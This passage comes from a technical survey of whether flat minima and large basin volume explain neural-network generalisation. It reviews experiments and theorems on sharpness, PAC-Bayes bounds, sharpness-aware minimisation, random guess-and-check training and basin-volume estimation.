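The second term favours wide stretches and fades as the learning rate falls. For example, let c = ½(y − 3)² and let the curvature be a = e^y. If ηs²/4 is 1, the weights hover around y = 2, where the curvature is 7.4. As the learning rate falls to zero, they move to y = 3, where the loss is lower but the curvature is 20.

### A minimum as a slowly moving region

Defenders of the flat-minima account can reply that a "minimum" can be the slowly drifting region in which the weights fluctuate, and need not be a point of rest. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, take a similarly practical view of the river valley, calling it "only an approximate mechanistic model" that has nevertheless been useful.

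This reading can still be tested. It predicts, for example, that the region becomes sharper as the learning rate falls, which Kalra and colleagues observed in small GPT-style models. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found a similar rise in the estimated sharpness of five language models, and *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found one in a transformer with 160 million weights. Experimenters choose when the learning rate starts to fall, which helps them separate its effect from that of longer training.

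A model in a wider region should also lose less of what it has learned when later training moves its weights. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that higher learning rates and shorter decays in pretraining gave a better trade-off between learning new material and forgetting old material during fine-tuning.

Optimisers whose steps don't shrink near the river should need learning-rate decay most. Muon is one, because it fixes the overall size of each update. When Shen and colleagues trained a small language model with Muon at a constant learning rate, the loss fell rapidly for 500 steps and then levelled off at a relatively high value. Their experiments suggest that switching to AdamW later in training can keep the fast early progress and improve the final stage.

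Two models in equally flat regions can have learned very different amounts, because how far training progresses depends on the starting point, the learning rates used along the way and the training budget.

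## Do flatter solutions generalise better?

The last premise of the flat-minima account is that flat solutions generalise better than sharp ones. This holds for some kinds of model and in some comparisons between trained networks, but not in general. The theoretical arguments for it depend on assumptions about the size of the weights as well as the curvature of the loss. Networks that differ in sharpness also usually differ in other ways.

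### Fewer bits per weight

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that weights at a flat minimum can be imprecise, so the network has a shorter description. In a direction with curvature h, the loss stays within ε of its minimum over an interval of width 2√(2ε/h). If the weight could have been anywhere in a range of length R, specifying it this precisely takes about

log₂(R / 2√(2ε/h))

bits. With R = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 5.1 bits for a curvature of 1 and 8.5 bits for a curvature of 100.

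The total number of bits depends on every curvature, not only the largest. In the earlier comparison of two 100-weight minima, the one with equal curvatures takes about 514 bits, while the one with a single dominant curvature takes about 189, although it is 100 times as sharp.

A short description limits overfitting because there are few short descriptions. At most 2^k networks have descriptions of k bits, so if k is small, a bad network among them is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network that fits n examples exactly has a test error of at most

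(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing at most 10% error leaves about 7,200 bits to describe the weights. That is about 0.004 bits per weight for the classifier with 1,649,402 weights that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained. Nearly all the weights would have to matter so little that they need no description.

The argument also assumes that the code, including the range of each weight, doesn't depend on the training data. In the two-weight network, the weights (10, 0.1) need more precision than (1, 1) but compute the same function. A long description of the weights therefore doesn't show that the function is complex.

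### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the code with a prior P, a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, usually the trained weights plus Gaussian noise. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a bound that, in its simpler form, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

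test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

The KL divergence measures how far Q is from P. If P is centred at w₀, Q is centred at w, and both have standard deviation σ in every direction, then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²)

Suppose the trained weights are at distance 10 from the centre of the prior and tolerate noise of σ = 0.1. The KL term is 100/0.02 = 5,000, which with 50,000 examples adds about 0.22 to the error bound. If they tolerate only σ = 0.01, the KL term is 500,000 and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The exact form of the bound is tighter. If the noisy network makes no training errors, this form guarantees a test error below 0.10 when σ = 0.1, but still nothing useful when σ = 0.01.

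Flatness matters here because it determines how much noise the weights can tolerate. Noise of σ = 0.1 on each weight is hard to tolerate in a large network. With 1,649,402 weights, it moves the weight vector by about 128, far more than the distance of 10 to the centre of the prior.

The distance from the prior matters as much as the noise. With σ still at 0.1, doubling the distance to 20 quadruples the KL term and raises the amount added to the error from 0.22 to 0.45. A flat solution far from the prior can therefore have a worse guarantee than a sharper one nearby.

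Dziugaite and Roy applied the bound to networks trained on MNIST digits sorted into two classes. Starting from the SGD solution, they adjusted the centre of Q and the noise in each weight to minimise the bound. The bounds on test error were 16% to 22%, while the error measured on held-out data was about 3%. These were the first explicit bounds below 100% for networks with far more weights than examples. However, they apply to a network that draws new random weights for every prediction, not to the trained network.

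These bounds give only sufficient conditions, so a sharp solution may still generalise well. A quantity can also appear in a valid bound and still predict error poorly. For example, classical bounds get worse as networks gain weights, but larger networks often generalise better. We therefore need experiments to determine whether sharpness predicts test error.

### Small and large batches

Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks separately with small batches of 256 examples and with large batches containing a tenth of the training set. They repeated each run from five starting points and trained until the loss stopped improving. They then measured how far the loss could rise within a small box around each solution.

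| Data and network | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness ratio, large to small |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.03% | 97.81% | 167 |
| TIMIT speech, fully connected | 64.02% | 59.45% | 223 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow convolutional | 80.04% | 77.26% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 89.24% | 87.26% | 107 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow convolutional | 49.58% | 46.45% | 9 |
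| CIFAR-100, deep convolutional | 63.08% | 57.81% | 33 |

The large-batch solutions were sharper and less accurate in all six cases, but a larger difference in sharpness did not always come with a larger difference in accuracy. On MNIST, the large-batch solution was 167 times as sharp but only 0.2 percentage points less accurate, while in the shallow network on CIFAR-100 it was nine times as sharp and 3.1 points less accurate. Data augmentation and adversarial training reduced the accuracy gap, but the large-batch solutions remained relatively sharp.

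Batch size also affects the number of updates and the best learning rate. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributed the accuracy gap to too few updates in large-batch runs. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adjusting the number of updates can remove the gap completely, and a higher learning rate with warm-up allowed batches of up to 8,192 images on ImageNet without loss of accuracy. The original comparison therefore doesn't show that sharpness caused the worse results.

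### Thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings with three values each. Including repetitions and a second dataset, they trained over 10,000 networks. They stopped each run at about the same training loss, because even small differences in loss predicted generalisation.

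*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* tested how well more than 40 measures ranked trained networks by the gap between training and test error. It scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. Measures based on sharpness did best overall. One of them, worst-case sharpness adjusted for the size of each weight, had a correlation of 0.48, so it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly.

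They also varied one setting at a time and compared each measure with a simple rule that ranks networks by that setting alone, without using the trained weights. One such rule is to rank networks trained with higher learning rates as generalising better.

| Setting varied | Correlation of the rule | Correlation of sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 |
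| Batch size | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Depth | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Dropout | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Width | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Optimiser | −0.06 | 0.30 |

For the learning rate, weight decay and batch size, sharpness predicted generalisation little better than the setting itself did, or worse. It also largely missed the effect of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. But sharpness was useful across several settings, while a rule based on one setting covers only that setting. After Jiang and colleagues controlled for any two settings, sharpness still carried some predictive information, about as much as the true generalisation gap with random error of five percentage points added.

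A measure can predict generalisation well on average and still always fail in some cases. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million comparisons between pairs of networks. The networks in a pair differed in one setting, and each measure was used to predict which would generalise better. Every measure, including those based on flatness, was wrong with every random seed for at least one pair of settings. For example, a PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did well when depth rose from three layers to four, but failed completely when depth rose from four to five.

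### Transformers and fine-tuning

Those studies used convolutional networks on small images. Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether adaptive sharpness, which is invariant to rescaling, predicts test error in larger models. They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with generalisation, and a weak one, that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. Neither held in any of their main comparisons:

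- **Image transformers trained on ImageNet.** The 56 models had test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%. Their correlation with sharpness was near zero or negative, and by one version of the measure the flattest models tended to have the highest errors.
- **CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet.** CLIP is a model trained to match images with text. Sharpness did not identify the best of 72 versions on ordinary test images, and flatter versions did worse on altered kinds of image, such as sketches.
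- **BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.** The 50 versions of this language model differed only in their random seeds. They did about equally well on ordinary test sentences but very differently on a harder set, where the correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

They then trained 200 residual networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the residual networks, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those trained with the same augmentation.

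The learning rate explains much of this pattern. Higher rates gave flatter solutions both in training from scratch and in fine-tuning. For residual networks trained from scratch, a high rate can improve generalisation. In fine-tuning, a high rate overwrites features that CLIP learned from a much larger dataset, so the model performs worse on unfamiliar images. Flatness can therefore accompany better generalisation when training from scratch but worse generalisation when fine-tuning.

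A more specific measure of sharpness may still be useful. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) found that sharpness measured layer by layer, unlike sharpness of the whole network, could track the generalisation of models interpolated between the original and fine-tuned CLIP.

### Sharper networks that generalise better

A network may also be sharper because its task requires precision. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained small networks to separate two rings of points and then moved the rings closer together. At each spacing, all 100 networks classified every training and test point correctly, but their sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. With a narrower gap, a smaller change in the weights can push the boundary across a point.

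They also trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with several forms of regularisation, using ten random seeds and the same starting weights for each method. One method was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser designed to find flat solutions. The table gives the relative flatness scores, where a higher score means a sharper solution.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness score |
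|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The most accurate networks were the sharpest, but they also fitted the training images less completely. With cross-entropy loss, a less complete fit can by itself raise the curvature. For two classes, if the predicted probability of the correct class drops from 99.99% to 99%, the curvature with respect to the output rises about a hundredfold. The hundredfold rise in sharpness with augmentation may therefore partly reflect lower confidence. Even at 100% training accuracy, a drop from 99.99% to 99.98% would double the curvature.

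The results show that a lower sharpness score can be a poor guide when comparing different training methods, but the pattern had exceptions. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, SAM alone raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered another sharpness measure.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Correlations can't determine whether flatness itself improves generalisation, but training with an optimiser designed to find flat minima is a more direct test. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced such an optimiser, SAM. It is designed to minimise the highest loss within a radius ρ of the weights, which equals the training loss plus the largest increase within that radius.

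A bound on test loss motivated the method. The bound adds to this maximum a term that increases with ‖w‖²/ρ². As in the PAC-Bayes argument, the guarantee depends on both flatness and the size of the weights. The practical algorithm replaces the second term with ordinary weight decay.

Finding the exact maximum is too expensive, so each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g = ∇L(w) and move uphill by ε̂ = ρg/‖g‖.
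2. Compute the gradient at that point and apply it to the original weights: w ← w − η∇L(w + ε̂).

For example, suppose the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² is at (3, 0.3) and ρ is 0.1. The gradient is (−0.03, −0.30), so SAM first steps to about (2.99, 0.20). It then updates the original weights using the gradient there, (−0.08, −1.20). Near the valley floor, each update multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by about 1 − 2ηρ². With a learning rate of 0.01, the imbalance halves roughly every 3,300 updates, so the weights drift towards the flattest solution, (1, 1).

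Foret and colleagues tested SAM on image classifiers, with five runs for each setting. Because a SAM update needs two gradients, they let ordinary SGD make up to twice as many passes through the data and reported its better result. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, SAM reduced a wide residual network's test error from 18.8% to 16.5% and a PyramidNet's from 19.7% to 14.6%. On CIFAR-10, with stronger augmentation and longer training, it reduced the residual network's error from 2.2% to 1.6%. SAM also made training more robust to wrong labels.

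These gains don't establish that SAM works by lowering sharpness. An exact gradient of SAM's objective would include second derivatives, because ε̂ depends on the weights. Foret and colleagues left these terms out to save time, and including them in an initial experiment made the results worse. SAM also did better when each processor computed its own uphill step from its share of the batch. The most successful version therefore reduces sensitivity on small groups of examples, which can differ from the sharpness of the full training loss.

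In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues, SAM improved accuracy but increased relative flatness scores, which are higher for sharper minima. This suggests another mechanism, in which SAM makes networks robust in a few important directions without making them flat by broader measures. The difference in training loss between methods may still explain part of the result.

### When the flattest solutions memorise

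Wen, Li and Ma separated the effect of SAM from the effect of flatness by working out which solutions are flattest. Their task has d inputs, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained small ReLU networks on 100 examples with d = 30, using SAM with a batch size of one, which in theory favours a low Hessian trace.

For a network with biases, let x′ be the input with an extra 1 appended for the bias. If active unit j has output hⱼ and outgoing weight vⱼ, the squared length of the gradient at an exact fit satisfies

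‖∇f(x)‖² = Σⱼ (vⱼ²‖x′‖² + hⱼ²) ≥ 2‖x′‖ · |Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ| = 2‖x′‖ · |y|

With mean squared error, the trace is twice the average of this quantity over the training examples. For 30 inputs and answers of ±1, the trace is therefore at least 4√31, or about 22.3.

A network that has learned the rule needs four units to reach this minimum, one for each combination of the first two inputs. A network that memorises the training examples can also reach it. Every possible input is a corner of a cube, and a unit with a bias can separate one corner from all the others. With one such unit per training example, the network fits all 100 examples and returns zero for every other input. Its trace is also 22.3, because the lower bound doesn't depend on how many examples share a unit.

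A unit without a bias can't respond to only one corner, because it is active on exactly one of x and −x for nearly every input x. Wen, Li and Ma proved that, in networks without biases, all the flattest exact fits generalise once the number of examples is somewhat larger than d. They tested two more designs that rescale the hidden units' outputs using simplified forms of batch normalisation and layer normalisation.

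| Network design | Do all the flattest exact fits generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

(The theorem for batch normalisation needs a more complete training set than the experiment used.)

In the network with biases, SAM found a flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalised much worse. With layer normalisation, some of the flattest solutions memorise the data, yet SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly. It did so even when the experimenters fixed the size of the first-layer weights, so that growing weights could not produce the flatness. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to that solution.

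One possible explanation is that SAM favours simpler features. With batch normalisation, the four largest units in the SAM-trained network depended almost entirely on the two relevant inputs. One had weights of 18.58 and −18.58 on those inputs, while its other 28 weights had a combined length of 0.02. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) discusses a similar bias. But in theory, all the flattest solutions for the batch-normalised network have such features, so this result doesn't separate the two explanations. The layer-normalisation result does, but no one has established the mechanism behind it.

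### Positive theorems from 2026

Two recent papers prove guarantees for more realistic settings by restricting the function to be learned. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) studies multi-index models, in which the labels depend on only a few directions in the input. An example is the rule ReLU(θ₁·x) + ReLU(θ₂·x), where x has many Gaussian coordinates. The learner is a network with one hidden layer and no biases.

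Their first theorem concerns exact fits whose first-layer weights are badly aligned with the true directions. Rescaling can change the trace of such a fit, but for ReLU networks it can't bring the trace below about √n times the minimum, or about 100 times with 10,000 examples. The second theorem covers rules that are sums of functions that each depend on one direction. If there is little label noise and the network can represent the rule well, every exact fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalises. Solutions of intermediate flatness have no such guarantee.

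Vardhan and colleagues set the number of examples equal to the number of inputs, d, which is too few for the theorem to hold for ReLU units. With d Gaussian examples in d dimensions, for each example we can choose a unit that is active only on that example, even without a bias. A network of such units can fit arbitrary labels at the lowest possible trace, by the same calculation as in the cube example. Once there are more than about 2d examples, a unit usually can't isolate one of them, so the theorem needs at least that many.

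They also state that their results extend to networks with biases, because Gaussian examples would not all be corners of the smallest convex shape containing them. But d random points in d dimensions are always such corners, so the memorising construction of Wen, Li and Ma applies to these networks too.

In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive a PAC-Bayes guarantee for transformers on functions of T bits. They write each function as a sum of ω parity checks, each testing whether an even number of D chosen bits are 1. They construct a small transformer that computes the function and has a Hessian trace of order ωD³. If a trained transformer fits the data with smaller weights and lower sharpness than this construction, the same guarantee applies to it.

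Minimising a weighted sum of sharpness and weight size wouldn't ensure both conditions, because one quantity could rise as the other fell. Lintilhac and Shaikh therefore assume both conditions hold, but in their experiments both quantities were about 100 times lower in trained networks than in the construction. For ten parity checks of two bits each and inputs of 20 bits, the bound becomes informative with 8,192 examples if one of its terms is measured. The fully theoretical version needs about two billion examples, although there are only about a million possible inputs.

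The bound also gives a possible explanation for why intermediate steps help a transformer compute the parity of a long bit string. The bound grows exponentially with the string's length if the transformer must answer at once, but only linearly if it can write out intermediate results.

### Which version of the claim survives

Flatter solutions do not always generalise better. Rescaling produces sharp networks that generalise well, and Wen, Li and Ma describe memorising networks that are as flat as possible but fail on every new input. Their result also rules out the weaker claim that the flattest solutions always generalise.

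Flatter solutions often generalise better among convolutional image classifiers trained from scratch with the same optimiser, data and augmentation to the same final training loss. Even then, sharpness often adds little to predictions of generalisation based on the learning rate or batch size. The relationship can disappear or reverse in transformers, in fine-tuning, and when the solutions come from different training methods.

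The claim that flatter solutions generalise better is best supported for particular model classes. The theorems that support it either bound the size of the weights as well as the sharpness, or cover networks whose units can't each respond to only one training example. Neural shattering similarly limited the guarantees for dynamically stable minima.

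## Volume: would random search find the same solutions?

Flatness describes the region around one solution, while volume also depends on how many solutions of each kind exist. This allows a simpler account of training. If most of the weight settings that fit the data also generalise well, then any method that finds a fit will probably find one that generalises, even if the optimiser has no bias towards such solutions.

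### Two versions of the hypothesis

Researchers use the name "volume hypothesis" for two different claims. The first, which concerns only the network and the data, is that most of the volume of weights that fit the training data consists of weights that generalise well. The second is that training tends to end in the largest basins. This is a claim about the optimiser, and it could be true even if the largest basins contained poor solutions.

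Small differences in width produce huge differences in volume, because doubling the width in each of N directions multiplies the volume by 2^N. With a million weights, a basin that is only 1% wider in every direction has about 10⁴³²¹ times the volume. The narrower basins could outnumber the wider ones a billion to one and still make up a negligible share of the total volume.

### Guess and check

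The most direct test of the first claim replaces training with guess-and-check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random from a fixed distribution, called the prior, until the network fits the training data. The resulting network is a random sample from all the networks that fit, weighted by the prior.

In some models, no kind of solution has more volume than another. One example is the model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained to return 2 for the input (1, 1). If random search draws both weights uniformly between −10 and 10 and keeps the pairs that fit, the kept values of w₁ are spread evenly from −8 to 10. The output for the new input (1, 0) is w₁, so it could be anything in that range, whereas gradient descent starting with both weights at zero gives an output of 1.

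Multiplying random weights together makes values near zero more likely. Suppose each coefficient is a product of weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A single weight lies within 0.01 of zero 1% of the time, but a product of two does so 5.6% of the time and a product of three 16%. Random search is therefore more likely to find functions that barely depend on some of their inputs, even though it doesn't select for simplicity.

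*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains why such a preference can lead to generalisation. If random weights produce the true function with probability p, guess-and-check needs about 1/p guesses to find it, or about a million if p is one in a million. A wrong function can end the search early only if it fits every training example by luck. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 200 examples with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The chance that any of a million such functions fits all 200 is below 0.1%.

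The number of examples needed therefore grows with log(1/p). This is the description-length argument for flat minima in another form, since a function with probability p = 2^(−k) can be described in k bits.

Spare units can make p much larger than the number of weights suggests. For example, a network might have 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output, with each weight taking one of a few values, including zero. If a function needs only two hidden units, the other 48 can each have an outgoing weight of zero and any incoming weights, so only 250 of the 5,050 weights have to be right.

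With continuous weights, an outgoing weight is never exactly zero. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) therefore calculate how far the weights can vary while the function stays almost the same, so their volumes depend on robustness to perturbation. If a small ReLU network of width w and depth d approximates the true function well, then a random fit to n examples by a larger network of width W and depth D is wrong on at most a fraction wdWD/n of new inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a small network of width 5 and depth 3 and a larger one of width 1,000 and depth 10, wdWD is 150,000, while the larger network has about ten million weights.

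They also allow some training labels to be wrong. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the upper bound on error can fall to about Wε, where W is the width, but no lower. For a width of 1,000, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

### Random search against gradient descent

The experimental case began with the observation that very different optimisers all find solutions that generalise. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two others. All 13 versions generalised far better than a linear model, and Huang and colleagues attributed this largely to the geometry of the loss. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used optimisers that compute no gradients at all, including guess-and-check. With few training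 examples, their solutions reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced this result to the initial weights. Peleg and Hein used each method to train 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 training images. When they drew the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess-and-check hardly changed, because rescaling a layer of these networks doesn't affect which class they choose.

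Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss and gradient are tiny as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, and SGD almost stops learning. With smaller initial weights, SGD keeps increasing the margin between the training images and the decision boundary.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved nearly all of them on test images. The better solutions must therefore occupy only a small part of the volume of solutions that fit the training images. Increasing width improved the networks SGD found but made little difference to those found by guess-and-check, while increasing depth made the guess-and-check networks worse.

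Even so, the random fits scored 33 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 46 points for SGD. The experiments covered only two-class problems with at most 32 training examples, because the number of tries needed rises so fast with each added example. If random networks behaved like coin flips, fitting 32 examples would take about four billion tries.

*High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by estimating volumes with methods from molecular simulation. For four tasks, it calculated how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the volume generally peaked at solutions that performed at least as well on test data as those SGD found. An earlier study of a small network, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural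 network* (2022), had found a similar peak, at accuracies that rose with depth. Yang and colleagues also found that the advantage over SGD was larger in narrow networks and, in one task, faded at a width of 1,000.

### Counting the networks

Pakman and colleagues suggested that the two sides disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with all ten classes and 30, 300 or 600 training examples. Each weight in their networks was either 1 or −1, so a network with N weights had 2^N possible settings. They estimated g(A, Q), the number of settings that correctly classify A training examples and Q test examples.

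With about 76,000 weights or more, nobody can check every setting. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which comes from statistical physics, estimates the counts with a random walk:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g at the current accuracies by a factor f, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
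4. Once the walk has visited all combinations of accuracies about equally often, replace f with its square root. Stop when f is almost 1.

An ordinary random walk would visit each combination in proportion to the number of networks it contains. Dividing by these counts would make the visits even, so the values of g that even out the visits are estimates of the counts, up to a common factor. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel over overlapping ranges, and the longest run still took 645 hours.

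Among networks with no training errors, the number with a given test accuracy had a single peak and fell off rapidly on both sides. A network picked at random from this group would almost certainly have a test accuracy near the peak. The table compares that accuracy with that of full-batch gradient descent, adapted to binary weights.

| Data and network | 30 examples: random / gradient | 300 examples: random / gradient | 600 examples: random / gradient |
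|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

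Gradient descent's lead shrank from between 21 and 30 percentage points with 30 examples to between 5 and 14 with 600. For the deeper network on MNIST, however, it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

But a gap in accuracy tends to shrink as both methods approach 100%, and the ratio of their errors did not shrink consistently. For the base network on MNIST, random search made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent when both used 30 examples, and this ratio rose to 2.2 with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

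The amount of data can't fully explain the disagreement either. Pakman and colleagues say that Yang and colleagues used many examples, but Yang's training sets had only 40 to 2,500, which overlaps with the sizes in the table. In that range, one group found that typical fits were at least as good as those from SGD, while the other still found them clearly worse than those from gradient descent. Differences in the tasks, the networks, the binary weights or the quality of the gradient training may also matter.

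### A theorem about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that the first version of the hypothesis can fail in wide networks and hold in deep ones. The paper studies matrix factorisation, which learns an unknown matrix as a product of several weight matrices, sometimes with a nonlinear function between them. The training data are measurements, each a weighted sum of the unknown matrix's entries. To generalise, the learned matrix must also correctly predict measurements that the training data don't determine.

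The width theorem covers factorisations with no nonlinear function, or with one that is antisymmetric, such as tanh. As the width grows, guess-and-check's chance of generalising well approaches that of a random draw that ignores the training data. This happens because each entry of the product becomes a sum of many small random terms, and the entries end up as independent Gaussian numbers. Data that reveal 15 entries of a 5 × 5 matrix then contain no information about the other ten. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent generalises well in the two-layer linear case if the initial weights are small and the measurements are suitable.

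Depth has the opposite effect, because multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions far more than others. If each layer scales one direction by 1.2 and another by 0.8, then after 20 layers the first has been scaled by over 3,000 times as much as the second. The product is then close to a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. If the true matrix also has rank one, suitable measurements are enough to identify it approximately, and the probability that guess-and-check fails shrinks in proportion to one over the depth. This result is proved for linear networks, with the product rescaled to a fixed size.

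The width theorem also fixes how closely the network must fit the data, so it still allows for good generalisation at any given width if the requirement is stricter. It is compatible with Madhow and Wang's guarantee for ReLU networks, because that guarantee needs more data as the width grows, while Alexander and colleagues keep the amount of data fixed.

### How to measure a basin

Testing the second version of the hypothesis requires the volumes of individual basins. Huang and colleagues estimated them by starting at the trained weights and moving in random directions until the loss passed a threshold. If r is the distance travelled in a given direction and N is the number of weights, the volume is the average of r^N over all directions, multiplied by the volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1. This covers only the part of the basin that straight lines from the trained weights can reach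 without crossing the threshold.

In high dimensions, nearly every estimate of a basin's volume based on the distance to its edge in one random direction is far too small. Suppose a basin in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit from its center in half the directions and 10 units in the other half. Its volume is 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction mixes long and short axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the edge. That distance is typically only about 1.41, which gives an estimate of about 10¹⁴⁸ times the ball's volume. Averaging a thousand such estimates would typically still give a result more than 300 orders of magnitude too low.

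The formula is correct on average only because extremely rare directions contribute enormous values. A small basin can also look larger than a big one if a sampled direction lines up with one of the small basin's long axes.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. For large networks, they identify flat directions from the gradient sizes that Adam already records. If they knew the ellipsoid's axes exactly, every sample would give the right volume. Overestimates are very unlikely, so a method that gives larger estimates is almost certainly more accurate.

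They also replace ordinary volume with the probability that the initial distribution assigns to a region, because some weights have no effect on the network's outputs, which makes the ordinary volume infinite. They define the region by outputs close to those of the trained network rather than by low loss. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate the probability of drawing such a network at random as one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸).

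As a description length, this estimate comes to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store one. The true volume may be much larger than the estimate. Trained weights can also lie far from the initial distribution, which makes that distribution an inefficient code for them.

### Poisoned networks

To test whether poor solutions have smaller basins, Huang and colleagues trained networks to fit the real training set while doing badly on a second, "poisoned" set. These networks fit the real data but generalised badly, and their basins were much smaller than those of normally trained networks. Scherlis and Belrose found the same with an image classifier of 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network's volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, then fell below it around step 30,000, at about the time the losses on the validation and poisoned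 sets diverged strongly.

Fan and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with wrongly labelled images added to the training set. Adding only about 3% more images was often enough to shrink the basin noticeably, though small additions had no clear effect in some CIFAR-10 runs. If training favours large basins, the shrinkage would explain why training doesn't normally produce such networks.

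However, a poisoned network has to fit more examples than a normal one, and that alone could shrink its basin. Testing this requires extra examples with correct labels.

### Better solutions in smaller basins

Fan and colleagues trained networks on different amounts of correctly labelled data, then measured all their basins on the loss surface of the smallest dataset. A simple MNIST network trained on all 60,000 images reached a test accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 67.5% for one trained on 60. Both networks fit the 60 images, but the more accurate one had the smaller basin on the loss surface of those images.

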